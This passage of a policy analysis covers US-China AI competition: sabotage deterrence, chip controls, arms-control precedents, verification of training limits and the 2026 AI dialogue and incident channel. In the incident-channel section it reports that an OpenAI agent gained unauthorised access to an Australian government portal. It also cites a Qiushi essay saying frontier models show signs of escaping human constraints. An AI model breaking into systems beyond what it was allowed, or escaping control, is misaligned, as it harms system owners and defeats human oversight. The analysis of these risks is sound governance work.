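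False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence agencies were good at their work. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival starts a recursion, and the agencies detect 90% of real cases but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage a harmless project. It might act anyway, because missing a real recursion could be fatal. Each side would also know that the other was reasoning this way, which would give both a reason to strike first.

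The red line is also hard to place. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. AI systems already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and nobody can say exactly when they go from assisting people to working autonomously. He also argues that the plan is circular, because governments are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

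Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit. They add that most forecasts put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first argument is stronger, but it applies to an attack on a power grid, which everyone would notice, and a recursion could take place inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

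Even a well-timed attack might fail. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A lab whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

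Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on. They think sabotage would still delay the rival, make the riskiest methods less attractive, and divert money from research to protection. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the sabotage is meant to disable a project, not to punish anyone. That is fair, but a victim that can't identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

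Taiwan complicates Mazarr's point about targets. China can't easily disable hundreds of sites in America, but many of the chips for those sites come from one island off its coast. A blockade would therefore be one of the most effective forms of sabotage available to Beijing, and one of the most likely to start a war.

The deepest disagreement is over what makes a standoff safe. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would fail. He argues that because MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable, it rewards whoever attacks first, and he fears a "hair-trigger" balance. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America disperse and harden its own to remove a reason to attack them. Under MAIM, that hardening would look like preparation for a bid to dominate.

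Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that rivals will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so agreed steps and regular talks are better than improvisation. Their case is strong if superintelligence could arrive suddenly and give one state control over the rest. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none of them decisive. If he is right, threatening war over any one of them would be needlessly dangerous.

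Technological separation makes it harder to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. As Chinese labs move from rented American chips to Huawei's, Washington loses the option of cutting off a worrying project's computing power without damaging anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better security could also rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks. Washington would then have to choose between tolerating the project and using force.

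### When defensive controls look offensive

The US government says its chip controls keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces, while the Chinese government says they are meant to hold China back. Both could be sincere, because this is a security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that such dilemmas are worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

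AI does badly on the second test. The same processor can help design a weapon or run a hospital's records, so a rule that keeps it from the army also keeps it from the hospital. Officials' language has made the controls harder to see as purely defensive, since a country that only wanted to be safe might settle for a limited lead. In September 2022, weeks before the first broad controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

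The evidence on the first test is mixed. AI can help hackers find flaws and help defenders repair them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Each might also prepare for the worst it could imagine in the other's labs.

Controls look more defensive if they cover military buyers and exempt most civilian ones, and if Washington states what would lead it to relax them. They look more offensive if officials keep widening them, or if America speeds up its own most dangerous work while slowing China's. By these standards, the licensing rule of November 2026 is mixed. It exempts some commercial uses but otherwise covers large-scale computing for any company headquartered in China, military or not.

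Chinese measures raise the same problem. Beijing can describe its rare earth licences as a defence against American pressure, but they also restrict metals that go into F-35s. An American planner can't tell whether China wants bargaining power over tariffs or a weaker enemy in a war over Taiwan.

Washington could try to reassure Beijing with promises, but Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. AI may make the United States so powerful that breaking a promise would no longer do it much harm. The people who make the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they can dominate. Private ownership of the American labs does little to reassure Beijing, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest therefore think reassurance is more likely to work while Beijing is still unsure what AI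 can do and what Washington wants, because a modest effort might then be enough.

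## When rivals cooperate on shared dangers

The United States can promise not to abuse a lead in AI, but China would want some way to verify the promise. Governments faced the same problem when they tried to limit battleships, missiles and biological weapons, and they rarely solved it. Their few successes and some of their failures give a fair idea of what an AI agreement would need.

### The inspection problem

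Both sides in an arms race would usually gain by stopping, since each pays for weapons that mostly cancel out the other's. The standard explanation for why they continue is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a government could prove it wasn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Governments refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that help in a war, such as where the weapons are and what the army lacks.

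An agreement therefore needs inspections that catch enough cheating to deter it but don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model, with made-up numbers, shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 60, so a year of cheating has an expected gain of 5 after costs. The cheating state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, if its rival detects the programme or if the finished weapon reveals it. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the rival has a 44% chance of detecting the programme each year. If better technology raises the yearly chance of success to 15%, that threshold rises to 76%.

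Suppose that any inspection that catches more than 60% of cheating would also show the rival how to win a war. An agreement is then possible for the slower programme, with inspections that catch between 44% and 60% of cheating, but not for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections carried no military risk, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

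The example assumes that a government always punishes a cheat it has caught. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that the US government is typically reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a cheat expected punishment only half the time, even certain detection would barely deter it from pursuing the slower programme and wouldn't deter it from pursuing the faster one at all. Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to decide beforehand how to respond to violations.

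Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing international inspectors. The agency that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was supporting plots against him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Giving inspectors full access would have cleared Iraq of suspicion, but it would also have helped Saddam's enemies reach him. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

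The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the problem of inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

A later agreement made inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then concluded it couldn't accept them on its own soil. For the 1987 INF Treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew some cheating might escape such checks, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

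### Why AI is hard to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies to find out why governments had managed to limit some and not others. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will see more of a country's other secrets when it uses the technology more widely.

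The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, which makes a weapons programme hard to tell from a civilian one. But nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little else there. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

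Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Space technology came to fit this description in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

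Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for nearly everything. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead, because others can observe its effects. Governments could, for example, ban certain cyberattacks without trying to ban the models capable of them. But a violation would come to light only after it had done harm, which might be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for an AI system that escapes human control.

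However, their verdict on AI is an extrapolation, because their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors. The difficulty of limiting AI also depends on what governments try to limit. The largest training runs need enormous buildings full of specialised chips, which are easy to spot, so a limit on those runs would be easier to monitor. Separating civilian from military use would still be difficult, because the same building may be used to train a model, answer customers' questions and do work for the army.

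Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to limit. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on freezing their missile forces, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, where American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, and Vaynman and Volpe credit the silos, but probably both helped. An AI agreement could create a similar distinction by allowing large training runs only at declared sites, so that a large run anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

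### Four successes and two failures

The two theories suggest four conditions to look for in past cases. Both sides must believe the danger threatens them, as in the trust game. They must be able to detect cheating, or have no need to, and they mustn't give away too much. Somebody also has to push for the agreement.

| Case | Did both sides fear the danger? | Could they see cheating? | What did they give up? | Who pushed for it? |
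|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, after the Cuban missile crisis | There was little to cheat on | Almost nothing | Strategists, then both leaders |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes, mostly from abroad | Tests above ground and under water | Scientists, the public, American and British leaders |
| Nuclear-weapon locks, early 1960s | Yes | They had no need to | Basic American designs | American officials and experts |
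| Smallpox eradication, 1958–1980 | Yes | Yes, outbreaks were visible | Vaccine, money and staff | Soviet health officials, then the World Health Organization |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only in part | Only with sweeping inspections | Too much for Moscow | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Only in part | No | Weapons Washington had already renounced | Britain and the United States |

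During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a hotline, a direct teletype link encrypted with single-use tapes so that neither had to reveal its own ciphers. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when American and Soviet warships were close to each other in the Mediterranean. A hotline is easy to agree on because it doesn't limit what anyone can build.

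The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963. Fallout from tests had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, so both populations had reason to fear it. Negotiators first tried to ban all tests, but underground explosions could look like earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. The negotiators resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could detect most other tests from abroad. The superpowers went on testing underground, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964.

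Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how the United States shared this and other nuclear safety technology. In the early 1960s, American officials passed the basic idea to the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing the design of a weapon. A lock on a Soviet bomb also made Americans safer whether or not Moscow ever confirmed installing it, so no inspections were needed.

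The same approach worked less well with more complicated technology. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's findings, such technology requires close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the danger. Safer AI might likewise lead an army to use it in more dangerous roles.

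In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Everyone gained from eradication, and a country could hardly hide an epidemic for long. Meanwhile, the Soviet military was producing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme. The weapon became more dangerous once other countries stopped vaccinating. The health officials' cooperation did not limit what the military did.

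In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that a United Nations body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. Washington would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviets would have had to open their country and stop their own bomb project while America still had a monopoly. Hatz reports several explanations for the plan's failure, including growing hostility, secrecy and domestic politics. One of the studies she reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

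The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better than the Baruch Plan because the superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Beijing might see an American proposal to freeze AI at its present level much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Even if Beijing believed in the danger, agreeing to the freeze would mean accepting second place.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the production of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. President Yeltsin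 admitted to the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it.

Alibek later recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. The convention gave Washington no way to show that it wasn't. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Its two objections, that inspectors would endanger company secrets and would not reliably catch cheats, match the two parts of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

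The four successes all demanded fairly little of either side, and none required letting foreign inspectors into a weapons factory. They are good precedents for an AI hotline or warning system, but weak ones for a limit on AI capabilities. The INF Treaty is closer to such a limit, and it came four decades into the Cold War, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by domestic political change can make arms control possible. States that relied on informal understandings may hedge by formalizing them with light monitoring, while states that expected deception may take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. If this applies to AI, a change of leader in Washington or Beijing could make arms control possible as well as endanger the present truce.

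### Safety research that rivals could share

Governments that can't yet agree on limits might still cooperate on making AI safer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of such cooperation. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways neither side wants. It could help one country catch up with the other. It could expose secrets, for example if researchers needed to know a power grid's weaknesses to test whether an AI system could attack it. And it could let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

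The first two risks arise because many safety methods also improve AI. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it can just as well teach a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can help someone train it to do so. Even research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to labs short of chips.

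Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and judged two of them safer than the others. One is verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system or a data centre. A method for checking how much computing power a lab used is unlikely to improve anyone's model. The main dangers are that researchers would have to discuss sensitive hardware, and that one side might plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

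The other is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard procedure for assessing a new model. These mostly consist of what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies, but that is a familiar commercial problem.

Joint evaluation of models is riskier because testers need ways to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and those methods can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once raised its scores on many tasks. Tests for weapons knowledge may also require classified information, though tests for false or biased answers don't. Shared infrastructure is risky because a computing cluster built for safety research could train almost any model, and a partner could tamper with it.

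RAND is more cautious and would mostly avoid technical subjects. It prefers topics such as risk management and incident reporting, where the United States could learn something. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months might matter if progress became much faster.

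The two analyses agree about protocols and differ over verification. Bucknall and colleagues have the better case on verification, because research on it could make larger agreements possible. A shared definition of an incident is useful, as the hotline was, but it wouldn't help either government check a limit on training. Joint verification research also has a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This Joint Verification Experiment helped bring an older treaty on the size of underground tests into force two years later. However, Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of each area, so their ranking doesn't show where joint work would do the most good.

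### How inspectors might check a limit on training

Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if the chips worked at 40% of their top speed, so inspectors would start by finding out where the chips are.

Each country would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to look for undeclared data centres. Inspectors could study records from the companies that supply chips, cooling systems and other specialised parts. They could visit construction sites to check that the builders add no hidden rooms. Satellites, including those with infrared cameras, could look for buildings that give off unexplained heat.

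Rivals verifying an agreement on AI development could ignore most of the world's processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests excluding most ordinary computer processors and graphics chips that aren't meant for data centres, along with sites too small for a large training run.

The hardest step is checking what the remaining chips are doing. A data centre barred from training a huge model may still serve millions of users, and shutting it down would be very expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips, and slowing the connections between groups of chips. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question, so slow connections would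 hamper training far more than ordinary service. Inspectors could also question implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

Some of this would work today. Inspectors can count chips, and a cluster of 29,000 is hard to hide from a government that knows where to look. But the two governments wouldn't start with a complete list of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China has smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, enough to carry out 22 such runs at once. Owners who declared these chips would be admitting they broke American law, so an agreement might need to include an amnesty.

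Other parts don't work yet. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware that would securely record how a chip was used as still at an early stage, and it would have to withstand tampering by the country that owns it. A country could also avoid inspection by spreading training over many places. Sixty sites with 500 chips each could together carry out the run in the example, and each site might fall below the size that inspectors monitor. Such a run would be slower and less efficient today, but researchers are improving the method.

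The line between training and use is also blurring. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, and much of that work looks like answering users. Large numbers of AI systems doing AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most dangerous development, might never need a banned training run.

Better methods would also gradually weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years a lab could use just under 10²⁶ operations to build a model that would need eight times as many today. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

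Inspectors would also run into Coe and Vaynman's problem. Someone who counts chips in a data centre may learn how its owners protect it, which would help a thief steal the model or an enemy sabotage the building. This information would be especially valuable if the two governments were deterring each other with threats of sabotage. External sensors, like the one at the Soviet missile factory, reveal less than visits do. A neutral agency could limit its reports to whether a country was complying, but each side would have to trust that the other's spies hadn't joined the agency, and Iraq had good reason to suspect spies among its inspectors.

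Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian companies' sites that play no part in national security. This gives AI an advantage, because many of the largest American data centres still roughly fit that description. They will fit it less well as armed forces come to rely on the same models and cloud companies. Waiting for better verification technology could therefore make inspections harder to accept, even as they become more accurate.

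### Does decoupling help or hurt?

Chips are easiest to count when only a few companies make them and inspectors can see the companies' records. The export controls help up to a point, because they have led American officials to track who buys advanced processors, and under the rule of November 2026 exporters must report regularly on some shipments abroad. A government could use the same records to verify an agreement.

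But export controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips. And as Chinese labs switch to Huawei's processors, the production records will be in China, where Washington can see them only if Beijing agrees. Verification would then depend on inspectors at Chinese chip factories, which are large and few, like uranium enrichment plants. If every Chinese chip came from such a factory, inspectors could count new chips as they left. The present mixture of licensed, smuggled, rented and domestically made chips is probably harder to count than chips would be under either open trade or complete separation.

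Counting at factories would require Beijing's consent, though, and China's factories hold some of the secrets it most wants to protect. SMIC's methods for making advanced chips without the best machines would interest American officials who want to tighten the equipment controls. As long as Washington is trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking, China could reasonably fear that an inspector's report would lead to new American restrictions, which makes inspections harder to arrange.

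Separation also reduces what each side can learn about the other without inspections. American researchers can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission. If Beijing starts keeping its best models within China, as Fedasiuk expects, they will lose this way of assessing what Chinese labs can do.

The loss of contact between experts may be harder to reverse. Ding's cases suggest that cooperation on complicated technology requires trust between people who know each other's work, and that they can't build this trust in the middle of a crisis. In nuclear security, such contacts have survived, but they can do little alone. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work by Stanford University and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. It built on long relationships between scientists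 in the two countries. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this field. Experts still met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

American and Chinese AI researchers began with closer ties than American and Soviet nuclear scientists ever had. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field had no foreign author. Export controls on chips needn't end this work, because American rules exempt published research. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools openly, and that work could probably use the same exemption. Visa refusals, bans on joint projects and fear of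 investigation would do more damage. Washington could therefore keep its chip restrictions and still protect these contacts, but it would have to treat the contacts as part of its security policy, as it eventually did with the Soviet Union.

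## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI began in 2024, lapsed, and resumed in 2026. The two governments have published no signed bilateral agreement on AI. Some of their commitments appear in statements that both issued, but the latest, on military decisions, comes from a television interview with the American treasury secretary.

| Meeting | What came out of it | Who announced it | What exists to carry it out |
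|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks | Both governments | Nothing lasting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | No means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments would hold an AI dialogue | China's foreign ministry | The dialogue set up in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | A date for one exchange, but no published rules for the channel |
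| Washington, September 2026 | The two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication | China's foreign ministry | A working group that met in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | The US treasury secretary | Nothing either side has explained |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva talks followed a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while regional diplomats from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

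Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American national laboratory, judged the results modest. A Chinese press release in August 2024 pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but Biden left office before one took place.

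In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither country had to give up much. Washington had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and there is no sign that Beijing wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The statement covers only the final decision. Under it, an AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend targets, and a person could start a war because they trusted a false warning from it.

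The Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a member of the outgoing administration recalls urging Trump's team to continue the dialogue and finding little interest. Trump's team reconsidered in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of May 17, recorded their wish for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

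Responsibility for the AI talks went mainly to trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was because they already met often and had a working relationship. The analysis predicted that they would concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. The arrangement makes meetings easier to schedule, but it also ties AI safety to disputes over chips and rare earths, so a breakdown in the trade truce could now interrupt the AI talks too.

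In New York shortly before the September summit, US and Chinese trade teams discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents.

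The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but a lab that took the American term literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was outside the channel's scope. Neither government has published a definition that would settle this.

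The White House also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The Chinese statement promised that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides would sign it, which makes it the most formal document promised at the summit, though it isn't specifically about AI. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Ten days later, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese defence spokesperson described the meeting as an exchange of views on avoiding miscalculation and did not mention a signature.

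The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 are harder to reconcile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, without mentioning the military. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

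Xi's phrase is broad enough to include what Bessent described, and the two presidents may have gone further in private. But a Chinese official could cite the published text to deny that China made a military commitment. By contrast, both governments reported the nuclear statement after Lima.

Bessent also gave two versions of the commitment. In the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second would allow a drone to choose and attack a target on its own during an operation that a general had approved. Even the first does not define how involved a human must be. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, with 86 seconds for each, might still count as involved.

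Trump was even less specific, telling NBC that the two sides favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

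### How an incident channel would work

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists the incident among the reasons for public alarm. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation. The channel's most basic use would be to let Washington quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

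The two governments have not said what they would report or to whom. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* offers a fairly complete design, based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea. Officials would first agree on what counts as an incident. They would regularly exchange information about risks and domestic rules, settle in advance how to notify each other, and meet after an incident to review it.

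The definition determines how often either side uses the channel. The American proposal covers only threats to national security, which would keep the messages few and important. It would also exclude near misses, such as an agent that broke into a foreign network and did no damage, though both sides would probably learn the most from these.

Employees of a private company will usually be the first to learn of an American incident. They would have to tell the US government before it could tell Beijing, which is one reason Godek and Elmgren want industry and cybersecurity representatives in the working groups. For military AI in the physical world, they would adapt the two defence ministries' existing channels, including their telephone link.

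Domestic reporting deadlines limit how quickly one government could warn the other. A 2025 California law gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. Chinese rules issued the same year gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. An American warning might therefore arrive long after Beijing had noticed an intrusion and begun to respond. A workable channel would probably need a short first message on which system was responsible and whether its owner had stopped it, with the explanation to follow.

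Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose it thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington always reports accidents. If Washington would also disguise 80% of its attacks as accidents, a report should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an attack only from 50% to 44%. If the report has to include technical records that Washington could fake for only 10% of its attacks, the estimate should fall to 9%.

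Each side would be most reluctant to hand over those records. An account of how an American agent got in could reveal what the model can do, and perhaps an unpatched software flaw. A Chinese lab explaining an accident might have to admit using smuggled chips. A victim that described the damage would tell its rival which of its own networks were weak. A government that warned its rival about a danger inside the rival's lab would reveal how closely it had been spying.

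A channel could also lead Beijing to expect a report after every accident. Beijing would then be quicker to treat an unreported intrusion as an attack, even when the American company had not noticed what its agent was doing. The two governments could reduce this danger by letting the side that detects an intrusion ask about it first.

Calls on such a channel might go unanswered. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, its defence minister declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain such dialogues if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A channel between technical staff might meet those conditions better than one run by trade negotiators, because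 suspending it would send a weaker political signal.

### Pressure to slow down

Both governments face calls at home for more caution, and in China some of these come from within the state. China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*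 (2026).

Officials learn from Qiushi which ideas are acceptable, so the essay makes it easier for them to raise the danger of losing control of AI. It is also some of the best evidence so far that part of the Chinese establishment fears a catastrophe as well as an American victory. A mutual pause would require that fear of catastrophe. However, the essay isn't policy, and safety standards wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down.

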